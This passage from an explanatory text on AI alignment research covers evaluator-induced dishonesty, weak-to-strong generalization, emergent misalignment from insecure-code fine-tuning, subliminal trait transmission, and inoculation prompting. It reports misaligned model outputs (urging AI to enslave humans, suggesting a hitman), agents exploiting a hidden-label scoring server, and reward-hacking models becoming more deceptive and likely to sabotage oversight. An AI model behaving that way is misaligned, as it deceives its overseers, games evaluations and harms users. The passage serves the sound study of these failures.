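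A policy is a rule for choosing answers from the available information. Here, U gives a score of 1 for the answer that is most probably true given the agent's information, and V gives a score of 1 for the answer that the evaluator believes. The evaluator is whoever, or whatever, provides the feedback. Friedl and colleagues prove two results about agents that do as well as possible in training:

1. **If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every such agent is dishonest.** A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's answer differs from its best guess about the truth. The agent scores more by giving the evaluator's answer, as with the full set of 1,000 programs.
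2. **If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a dishonest agent.** This result requires the training strategy to be "indifferent" between agents that do equally well in training.

The proof for the error-free case is short:

1. Take an agent that maximises V everywhere, so it always gives the answer the evaluator believes.
2. In training, the evaluator's belief always matches the answer that is most probably true. The agent therefore maximises U there as well.
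3. An indifferent strategy may output any agent that maximises U in training, so it may output this one.
4. Outside training, there is a situation where the evaluator is wrong. The agent gives the wrong answer, although it has the information to give a better one.

For example, suppose the evaluator believes the sun shone whenever a report shows no rain and a temperature above 20°C, and this belief is correct for every training report. A later report comes from a town where strong winds have raised enough dust to hide the sun. An agent could infer the dust from the wind speed and still answer that it was sunny.

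### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but not a high probability of it. It would still hold if a strategy produced an honest agent in 999 out of 1,000 runs.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. Once a strategy may output any agent that does perfectly in training, the proof only has to show that one of those agents is dishonest. Real training methods have inductive biases, and if a developer could prove that a method always reached the direct translator, the theorem would not apply to it. Nobody has such a proof, so for now developers' strategies are indifferent in this sense.

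The proof is narrower than Friedl and colleagues' summary, which extends the result to every feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour. Two agents can behave identically in training and receive identical scores, while inductive bias makes one of them much easier for training to reach. The theorem also doesn't cover strategies that treat agents differently because of what is inside the network. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which study a network's internal workings, to provide feedback.

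In another way, their version of the problem is easier than the real one, because it assumes that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables. A model might have no variable that corresponds to the one a person asks about, which would make it unclear what would count as an honest answer.

### Students that outperform their supervisors

Experiments can show which function training tends to reach. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human labeller with a small language model and asked whether a larger model could learn to do better than its labels. Their method, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) and other later studies follow, has three steps:

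1. Fine-tune a small model on true labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on labels that the supervisor generates for new examples.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do.

The main measure is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

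If the supervisor is right on 70% of test cases, the student on 75% and the ceiling model on 90%, the PGR is 5/20, or 0.25. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. The measure becomes unreliable when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. With a ceiling of 72%, one percentage point of noise in the student's accuracy would change the PGR by 0.5.

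Burns and colleagues used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, the largest of which took millions of times more computation to pretrain than the smallest. The student models almost always outperformed the models that supervised them, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | A confidence term in the loss |
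| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on the previous one's labels |
| Predicting preferences between ChatGPT replies | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Extra fine-tuning without labels |

The confidence term rewards the student for making confident predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, but it made results slightly worse for smaller students. The poor result on ChatGPT replies is more worrying for alignment, because developers use that task to build reward models.

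These results don't contradict the theorem about learnable mistakes, which concerns agents that maximise the training score. Burns and colleagues expect a student with unlimited data to copy its supervisor perfectly, which would give a PGR of zero. Their students trained only briefly on limited data and were far from copying their supervisors perfectly. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell, sometimes within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required true labels.

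The rate at which the student agrees with the supervisor measures copying more directly. If the supervisor is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions, the student is right on 75, and they agree on 81, then the student has repeated 18 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes, corrected 12 and made 7 new ones. Burns and colleagues found that ordinary students copied some mistakes, but that larger students copied fewer than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn the mistakes.

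### Which mistakes a student inherits

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) explains part of this in theory: a student inherits those of its supervisor's errors that it can represent and may filter out the rest. The most accurate supervisor therefore isn't always the best one. Suppose one supervisor is wrong on 10% of cases, all of a kind that the student can recognise, and another is wrong on a random 20%. A student that learns the most likely label for each kind of case inherits all of the first supervisor's errors and almost none of the second's.

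Researchers disagree about what makes the filtering possible. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three common explanations: the student has more capacity, its training penalises complexity more, or its training stops early. It then looks at the number of examples the teacher labels, using linear regression in which the teacher and student have the same capacity and the student trains to convergence. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, for some regression problems, the student outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. The theorem needs further assumptions and can't hold for every teacher and student, since a student can disagree with a good teacher by being wrong.

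A more direct approach is to work out which weak labels are correct. *Trust Functions* (2026) takes this approach. It notes that in earlier work, models trained on weak labels still performed worse than models trained on true labels. It also warns that confident but wrong labels do much more damage when the new data differ from the data the supervisor learned from, as would happen if people supervised work beyond their ability.

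### Training on a model's own labels

Another way to avoid copying labellers' mistakes is to do without their labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had pretrained models label the data themselves. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for a set of labels with a high score:

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

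The model supplies the probabilities, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The sum is high when the labels seem to follow a single idea that the model can recognise. For instance, a model given "honesty is more harmless than lying" marked true should assign a high probability to "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" being true as well. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search might give every example the same label, which would make each label easy to predict. Simple rules define what counts as a contradiction, such as the rule that A can't be better than B while B is better than A.

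Checking every possible set of labels would take too long. The search starts with about eight random labels, adds or revises one at a time, and repairs contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, so that early mistakes don't become permanent. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on the labels it produced. The table compares each model's accuracy on new examples with that of the same model fine-tuned on other labels.

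| Task | Model's own labels | Dataset's labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

In the last task's dataset, each training label came from one annotator, and each test label came from a majority vote of four. The blog post task is the closest match to the problem of latent knowledge, because people got only 60% of the answers right. The model could do much better than human labellers, and the method brought out that ability without using the true answers.

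Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's 2025 model, with a reward model built from 5,000 comparisons that the pretrained model had labelled. On average, it matched an assistant trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. Another reward model scored the two assistants, so the result doesn't show directly which one people would prefer.

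People still specified the goal in these experiments by writing each task's description and the rules about contradictions. The method also fails when the model has no way to infer the goal. When Wen and colleagues defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better, its accuracy was no better than chance.

Coherence also doesn't distinguish truth from what people believe, because labels that followed common human opinion could be just as predictable and free of contradictions as true ones. Wen and colleagues' success with common misconceptions shows that the method's labels don't always follow popular opinion, but that dataset covers errors that people have already identified and written about.

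### When a different idea stands out more

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when truth isn't the most prominent pattern in the data. They compared methods that use no labels with "easy-to-hard" methods, which train on simple cases whose answers people know. Some used prompts, and others used probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's internal activity. No method worked reliably on all the tests:

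- **Misleading patterns.** When the prompt indicated that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When Canavan and colleagues asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.
- **Rare cases.** The methods had to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on data that was 99% or 100% safe. Only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It had learned from simple comparisons of numbers and scored 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 with one of 8 billion.
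- **Questions without a factual answer.** Methods that scored well on maths were often about as confident in their verdicts on political values as in their verdicts on the maths.

Reading a network's internal activity doesn't solve the problem by itself, even though a theorem about behaviour doesn't cover this approach. A probe trained without labels may find a direction in that activity that tracks politics instead of facts. Combining several methods helped on some tests, but not reliably.

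Canavan and colleagues didn't test weak-to-strong methods or any method that fine-tunes the model, so their results don't directly refute Wen and colleagues. In place of Internal Coherence Maximization, they used a prompting method that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026). Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues also warn that training only on easy cases works less well when the hard cases differ enough from the easy ones.

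### Experiments in which the researchers know the answers

All these studies measure success with true labels that the training method isn't supposed to use. These labels let researchers compare methods, find failures, and show that a student can become more accurate than the labels it was trained on. But the measurements can't show that the same method will work where true labels don't exist, because that depends on whether that setting is like the one studied.

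Burns and colleagues point out two important differences between their experiments and people supervising future models. A large model may have learned little about the mistakes of a small one, whereas future models will probably have learned a great deal about how people think, which could make people's mistakes easier to copy. Their models had also read human answers to similar questions during pretraining, and knowledge that no human has written down might be harder to bring out.

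True labels can also influence the choice of method. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against true labels many times during development, although they kept the largest model and about half of the language tasks for later tests. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a much more intensive search. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97, which cost about $18,000.

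The agents could test each idea by submitting predictions to a server, which calculated the PGR from hidden true labels. They sometimes exploited this scoring system instead of finding a better training method. The best idea also worked on separate maths and coding datasets, while another worked on maths but not on coding. When the researchers tried one of the successful methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production data, the score rose by only half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect they hadn't drawn out the model's knowledge well enough, and that a better attempt might succeed.

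Developers could not run the same search on a task where nobody knows the answers, because the server would have no correct answers to score against. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures on such tasks could stay hidden until they cause serious harm. Developers could partly address this by asking questions whose answers, like Neptune, will become observable later. They could then compare the model's earlier answers with the facts, but they would still have to assume that it behaves the same way on questions whose answers will never be known.

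## What training data teach beyond their labels

The reporters and students in the previous section answered the kind of question that their labels covered. Fine-tuning a language model can also change its answers to kinds of questions that are not in the dataset.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests and replies. Every reply was code with an undisclosed security flaw. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also gives everyone on the computer permission to change the copy.

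The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new programming requests, as the loss had trained it to do. The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm and filtered out incoherent ones. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The model wrote that AI should enslave humans, suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband, and told a bored user to look for expired medicines to take. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

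The insecure-code model's misalignment was different from a loss of the tendency to refuse harmful requests. When the researchers fine-tuned another model to stop refusing such requests, it complied with them but didn't become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code model typically still refused explicit requests for harm, but it gave harmful responses to people who hadn't asked for them.

Log loss on the 6,000 replies has no term for advice about husbands, so the dataset does not determine that advice, as underspecification would predict. But the change was far from random. Something about flawed code made hostile answers more likely than, for example, answers about gardening.

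### The same code after a different request

Betley and colleagues looked for the cause by changing one part of the dataset at a time.

| What the user asks for in training | What the reply contains | Broad misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary help with code | Insecure code | About 20% of answers |
| Insecure code, for example for a class | The same insecure code | Nothing similar |
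| Ordinary help with code | Secure code | Nothing similar |

The second row is the most informative because its replies are the same as those in the first, yet the two datasets produced very different models. Fine-tuning scores each reply given its prompt, so the target is always a reply in a context. In one dataset the target is to give people the flawed code they asked for, and in the other it is to slip flaws into the work of people who expect sound code. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intention the examples seem to show matters as well as their content.

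A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the model treats each reply as the work of either a careful assistant or a malicious one, and initially assigns the malicious one a probability of 1%. The careful assistant writes insecure code in 1% of replies to ordinary requests, and the malicious one in 80%. By Bayes' rule, a single insecure reply raises the probability of the malicious assistant from 1% to 45%, and a second raises it to 98%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both assistants would have written it about equally often, and the probability would have stayed near 1%.

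Gradient descent doesn't apply Bayes' rule, so this is only an analogy. Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it contains anything like a malicious character.

### Characters in the network

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, did this at OpenAI. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity in one layer of a language model into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. Their version found 2.1 million features in GPT-4o. The search then went as follows:

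1. Run GPT-4o on a set of questions before and after fine-tuning on bad answers, and rank the features by how much more active they became.
2. Take the 1,000 most promising features and "steer" with each, which means artificially adding its pattern to the network's activity.
3. Keep the ten that changed misalignment most, and read the texts that activate them.

The strongest of the ten responds mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Several others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. Adding the toxic persona pattern to the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and subtracting the pattern from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment.

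One explanation is that a model learns to imitate villains during pretraining, because predicting novels, arguments and jokes requires learning how different kinds of characters speak. If fine-tuning then supplies thousands of examples of bad code, making the model write more like a villain raises the probability of those examples and lowers the loss. This change also makes the model more likely to express a villain's opinions about humanity and marriage.

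Two further results fit this account. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, for giving incorrect replies. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written demonstration, but the model still became broadly misaligned, which suggests that training drew on something already in the model. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes adopted a "bad boy persona". Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, so it doesn't depend on the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

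The steering experiments show that the feature can cause misalignment, but they don't show that fine-tuning causes it through this feature alone. The researchers selected the ten features because steering with them caused misalignment. Different datasets also produced different mixtures of bad behaviour, none of which matched what any single feature produced. For example, models trained on bad advice tended to give harmful advice, while the insecure-code model more often mentioned a wish for control.

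The amount of bad data needed to cause misalignment depends on the subject. In datasets of 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but not until 75% of the code was insecure. The toxic persona feature became more active when just 5% of the examples were bad, before the behavioural tests showed any misalignment. Developers could therefore use the feature as an early warning, at least for a problem they already know about.

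Training on good examples quickly reversed the effect. Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which cut its misalignment score to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice cut the score to 0.5%, even though it had nothing to do with code. But the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code, so the unrelated examples suppressed the general hostility better than the habit of writing insecure code. Some other kinds of misbehaviour hadn't returned to their original level after 180 steps, and Wang and colleagues warn that light fine-tuning may not repair other forms of misalignment.

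It is unclear how often this happens by accident. Language models wrote most of the bad answers in these studies. When Wang and colleagues used wrong answers written by people, broad misalignment appeared only where the fine-tuned model had also become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks didn't become broadly misaligned, but they did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

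### Traits passed on through numbers

A careful reviewer could find the flaws in insecure code, but other harmful training data can be harder to recognize. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" while it continued sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy on the sequences without that instruction. The copy gave misaligned answers, mostly to questions formatted like the training examples. A reviewer could still have noticed that the sequences often contained numbers such as 666 and 911.

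Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) report in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that a model can acquire a preference from training data that never mention it. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls, had it continue number sequences, and discarded any output containing anything but numbers and punctuation. They then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on what remained. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal had no such effect. The researchers call this transfer of a preference subliminal learning.

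Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. The teacher was a copy of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues removed 34 numbers with bad associations from its output, but the student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as students of aligned teachers. When the teacher instead wrote solutions to school maths problems and the researchers kept only correct, harmless-looking ones, the rate was about 8%.

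The trait generally passed only between models that had started from the same weights. Among pairs of different models, it passed only between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point. Putting the numbers in the student's prompt, instead of training on them, did not transfer the trait. Both results suggest that the numbers contain no hidden message about owls that any reader could decode.

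A tiny model shows how a trait can travel without a message. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and two outputs:

owl score = 2a + b

number score = a + 3b

Suppose a teacher model has two weights, a and b, and computes an owl score of 2a + b and a number score of a + 3b. Training it to favor owls in its output moves the weights in the direction that raises the owl score fastest, say by 0.2 for a and 0.1 for b. Both scores rise by 0.5, because they share weights. A student model starts with the teacher's original weights and is trained only to match the teacher's new number score. Gradient descent moves a by 0.05 and b by 0.15, which raises the number score by the required 0.5. It also raises the student's owl score by 2 × 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.25, half the teacher's gain, although no owl appeared in the student's data.

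If the student were a different network, with an owl score of 2a − b, the same change in its weights would lower that score by 0.05. A shared starting point matters because the same weights then serve the same function in both models.

Cloud and colleagues prove a general version. If the teacher takes one small gradient step on any loss, and a student with the same starting weights takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs on any data, the student's step never points away from the teacher's. Except in a rare borderline case, it lowers the teacher's loss too. To see why, write Δ for the teacher's change in weights and J for the matrix of slopes that converts a small change in weights into a change in outputs:

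teacher's change in outputs ≈ JΔ

student's change in weights ≈ step size × JᵀJΔ

overlap of the two changes in weights = step size × |JΔ|²

The overlap is a square, so it can't be negative.

The theorem gives only the direction of one small step, so it doesn't predict the size of the effect after thousands of steps. Later work found the effect to be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied mainly Qwen and Gemma, two families of openly available models. Researchers often fine-tune such models with LoRA, which reduces computing requirements by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small correction to them. The "rank" of the correction limits how many independent directions it can use. Subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks, and it disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights.

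The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. After training under Qwen's default prompt at one of the better ranks, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourites, up from 8.9%. With no system prompt, the figure was 12.9%. Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. They don't know what method OpenAI's fine-tuning service uses, so their results don't explain the stronger effects in OpenAI's models. A preference for an animal is also a very simple trait, a limitation Cloud and colleagues acknowledge, according to Nature Asia.

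Filtering is therefore a weaker safeguard than it looks for a developer who trains models on other models' outputs. Cloud and colleagues recommend tracking which model produced each dataset, as well as checking what the dataset contains.

### Using context on purpose

Requesting insecure code "for a class" protected a model by accident, and *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a method. The developer adds to the training examples an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, trains as usual, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

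Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish, in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals on other subjects too. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the resulting model answered in English and still often used capitals. In another test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Putting the instruction before only the Spanish half produced a model that reliably answered in French.

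The slope of log loss helps to explain why this works. When a model chooses between two replies and gives the recorded one a probability of p, the loss pushes up that reply's score with a strength of 1 − p. If the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1%, the strength is 0.99. If the instruction raises that probability to 90%, the strength is only 0.1, so there is little pressure to change the model's general habits. Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that the instruction works by making the behaviour less surprising.

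Including the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, and the model still learned to write the code. The sentence also reduced misalignment from a dataset of replies that expressed unusual tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Those replies were harmless but had still caused some misalignment, which counts against the idea that training data must show malicious behavior to have this effect. Tan and colleagues propose that the model treats even odd tastes as a sign of bad intent.

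In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured how well inoculation prompts keep a model from learning cruelty, and whether they also keep it from learning harmless habits. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on replies that manipulate or hurt people, adding one of three inoculation prompts to each example. A language model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers to new questions for cruelty, from 0 to 100. In a separate run, all the cruel replies were also in capital letters, a harmless habit that the model should still learn if the method is selective.

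| Training | Cruelty after mild data | Cruelty after severe data | Share of capitals learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.3 | 91.7 | 99.4% |
| With inoculation | 2.0 | 31.6 | 54.8% |

Inoculation nearly eliminated the effect of the mild data and removed about two-thirds of the effect of the severe data, but it also removed almost half of the capitals. Using one fixed prompt instead of three gave nearly complete protection but also blocked the capitals. Neutral instructions left 95% of the cruelty and random sentences left 97%, so the meaning of the prompt matters. The method is much better at preventing a trait than removing one. When the model had already become moderately cruel, further training with a single inoculation prompt lowered its score by only 8.7 points on average.

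Other limits appear when the wording of prompts changes. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You write insecure code", which was not used in training, could still bring out broad misalignment in an inoculated model. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tested six combinations of a wanted and an unwanted trait, and found that the unwanted trait also appeared under prompts that contained no request for it. The wanted trait weakened because it had appeared in training only alongside the inoculation prompt.

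Dymkiewicz and colleagues partly fixed both problems by adding a small set of clean examples that showed only the wanted trait. These made up 5% of the dataset, but the researchers repeated them until they made up 25% of training, and paired them with varied ordinary prompts. This reduced leakage and preserved more of the wanted trait. The method depends on identifying the clean examples correctly, since leakage rose when some were contaminated. Users can also still get the unwanted behaviour by asking for it directly, unless developers take further measures.

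### From written principles to training examples

Inoculation prompts describe behaviour that developers want to keep out of a model, but some developers also write long documents about the behaviour they want. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec, and the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a "formal framework for model behavior". Gradient descent can't apply a document's instructions directly, so developers have to turn them into something from which a loss or reward can be computed.

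One way is to turn principles into demonstrations:

1. Put a principle in a model's prompt along with a user's request, and have the model write a reply, or criticise and rewrite an earlier reply.
2. Delete the principle, keeping the request and the final reply.
3. Fine-tune the model on the result, so that it behaves as if the principle were still there.

Researchers call this context distillation. The "evil" number sequences came from the same procedure with a different instruction. Inoculation does the reverse by including the instruction during training and omitting it when people use the model.

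The other way is to grade replies against principles. A developer gives a grading model a principle and asks it which of two replies follows the principle better, or asks it to score a reply. The choices can train a reward model, and the scores can serve directly as rewards. Anthropic's constitutional AI method, published in 2022, combines rewritten demonstrations with these comparisons. Wang and colleagues also used a grader with written instructions when they rewarded o3-mini for incorrect answers.

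If the developer uses only these examples and grades, the document has no further influence on training, like the unrecorded aims of the two taxi companies. What the model learns from "respect people's choices" then depends on which requests the developer picks and how the model that writes or grades the examples interprets the phrase. Suppose a user plans to climb a mountain alone without training. The phrase could mean helping with the plan or warning the user first. A dataset of restaurant booking requests would fit both interpretations.

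OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, grouping its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it made the change because models are taking more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, updated the rules for settling conflicts between instructions, and added a section on using conversations and memories as evidence of what people want.

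These changes move the document from specific rules towards general aims, which cover more situations but leave more to interpretation. Examples can help settle the interpretation, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new ones have overdetermined answers. If every plausible reading of a principle gives the same answer, the example can't show which reading OpenAI intends, just as a CoinRun level with the coin at the far right can't show whether the goal is to reach the coin or to go right. An easy example may still help a reader who doesn't know the principle, but a model that already understands the easy cases needs hard ones.

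A model may also not fully match its developer's published specification. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Reuters, reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec. The company is exploring training methods to help models internalise its principles.

### Training on explanations

Developers can also put explanations into the training text. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text changes what a model learns from later examples. They invented a word for a special mode and generated documents about AI systems that behave unsafely in that mode and normally outside it. The documents typically showed an exchange with a comment explaining that the bad behaviour belonged to the mode and served safety research.

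They trained a base model with 120 billion parameters on 300 million tokens of these documents, mixed with ordinary text. After training it to chat, they fine-tuned it on risky financial, medical and sports advice, with a system prompt stating that the special mode was on. They then tested it with the mode off. A comparison model was fine-tuned with the same prompts but had not been trained on the documents.

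| | Risky advice | Other misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Without the documents | 49% | 41% |
| With the documents | 21% | 17% |

Both rows used the same risky advice and prompts, so the earlier documents changed what the model learned from the advice. Harmless features of the advice, such as being written in German, still carried over to new conversations. This is evidence that text about how to interpret examples can affect what a model learns from them.

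The practical gain is smaller than the table suggests. Ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no extra documents, reduced risky advice further and reduced other misalignment about as much. The method didn't work reliably on models from the same family with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts resembling those used in fine-tuning brought some of the bad behaviour back. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the documents combined explanations with sample exchanges. A direct test would be to train two models on the same exchanges and include the explanations for only one.

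### Does training text count as communication?

LaCroix argues that no choice of objective function will be enough for complex systems, because robust alignment requires linguistic communication. One argument for this comes from economics, where a "principal" delegates a task to an "agent", as an employer does to an employee:

1. Aligning an AI system is a problem of this kind, with people as the principal.
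2. Such problems come from a lack of shared information more than from conflicting aims.
3. Language is uniquely good at conveying information, because people can combine words to be as specific as they like.

LaCroix supports the second step with a result about contracts. If the principal knows everything the agent knows, a suitable contract can make even a selfish agent do what the principal wants. Conversely, agents with the same aims can still fail. Suppose one person thinks of a number, another has to guess it, and both win a prize if the guess is right. They want the same thing, but the guesser will probably guess wrong unless the other person can communicate.

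LaCroix also compares objective functions with early AI programs, which failed partly because programmers had to write every rule in advance. Deep learning removed many of those rules, but developers still fix the objective beforehand, even though people's values change. A system could try to infer an objective from what people do, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. But many objectives can explain the same behaviour, people don't always act in their own best interests, and asking someone what they want is much faster than watching them.

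These arguments make a good case that language helps, but a weaker one that it is necessary. The contract result assumes an agent who responds to incentives and a principal who can enforce the terms, and LaCroix accepts that it is an idealisation. Programs can also get information without language, as when a taxi program learns about metered fares from a ledger. LaCroix agrees that simple signals suffice for simple values, so the disagreement is over whether more examples could replace conversation for complex ones. LaCroix's fallback is the more modest conclusion that language is highly valuable for alignment.

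Language models train on enormous amounts of text, but LaCroix argues that this doesn't meet the requirement, because predicting words teaches a model the form of language and not its meaning, and people project meaning onto the output. The inoculation experiments count against the strongest version of this view. A prompt that described the bad behaviour protected the model, while a similar-looking one that left out the description didn't. Tan and colleagues also trained a model to write in capitals whenever its prompt called it Alice. A prompt based on the name worked as an inoculation against capitals only after that training. At least in their behaviour, the models responded to what the prompts described. LaCroix allows that this kind of functional understanding might be enough to solve some alignment problems.

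Even so, training a model on a text differs from telling it something. Numbers generated by the owl-loving model changed a student model that trained on them but had no effect on one that only read them in its prompt. Training uses text to adjust weights, and the adjustment can have little to do with what the text means. A new employee who reads "respect people's choices" can also ask whether that includes dangerous climbs, but a model can't get clarification from its developers during a gradient step.

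A conversation with a finished model comes closer to what LaCroix has in mind. The user can explain a goal, the model can respond with a clarifying question, and the user can change the goal later without retraining. But training determines whether the model asks such questions and how much the user's answer affects its later responses. Conversation also doesn't solve the problem that a model may have information its users lack. The model can describe a flaw in a plan that its users would have missed, but it can also assure them that the plan is sound despite the flaw.

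## Whether the trained system pursues its loss or reward

Training selects a model for low loss or high reward, but the model may not aim at either. People often treat being selected for a score and aiming at it as the same thing. For example, a model that assures its users that a flawed plan is sound may have learned to be reassuring because people rewarded reassuring answers, or it may be working out which answer will score best. It aims at the score only in the second case.

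Gradient descent moved the taxi program's price towards £3 per kilometre because that lowered the squared error, but the finished program just multiplies a distance by 3. A developer could delete the loss function without changing any fare. If the company corrected the £6 fare in its ledger to £8, the program would still output £6 until someone retrained it. A system that aimed at low loss would change its answer as soon as it learned about the correction.

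This suggests testing more complicated systems by keeping the task the same, changing what the system believes about the scoring, and seeing whether its behaviour changes. The taxi program can't pass this test because it has no beliefs about scoring. A large language model might pass, since it was trained on a lot of text about how developers train and test AI.

### Four meanings of "loss"

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, separates four things that people call a loss function:

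1. The computation that runs during training, which produces a number for each batch of examples and changes the weights.
2. The mathematical function, such as squared error, about which people can prove theorems.
3. A loss that supposedly represents a goal, as when someone wants a loss function "aligned with" writing good novels.
4. A loss that an agent cares about, as when someone says that a trained model wants to minimise its loss.

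Turner would keep using "loss" for the computation and the mathematical function. He accepts talk of agents caring about loss if the speaker explains what the agent cares about. The agent might be trying to keep a number in a computer's memory low, or to make predictions that match future labels. Overwriting the memory would achieve the first aim but wouldn't help with the second.

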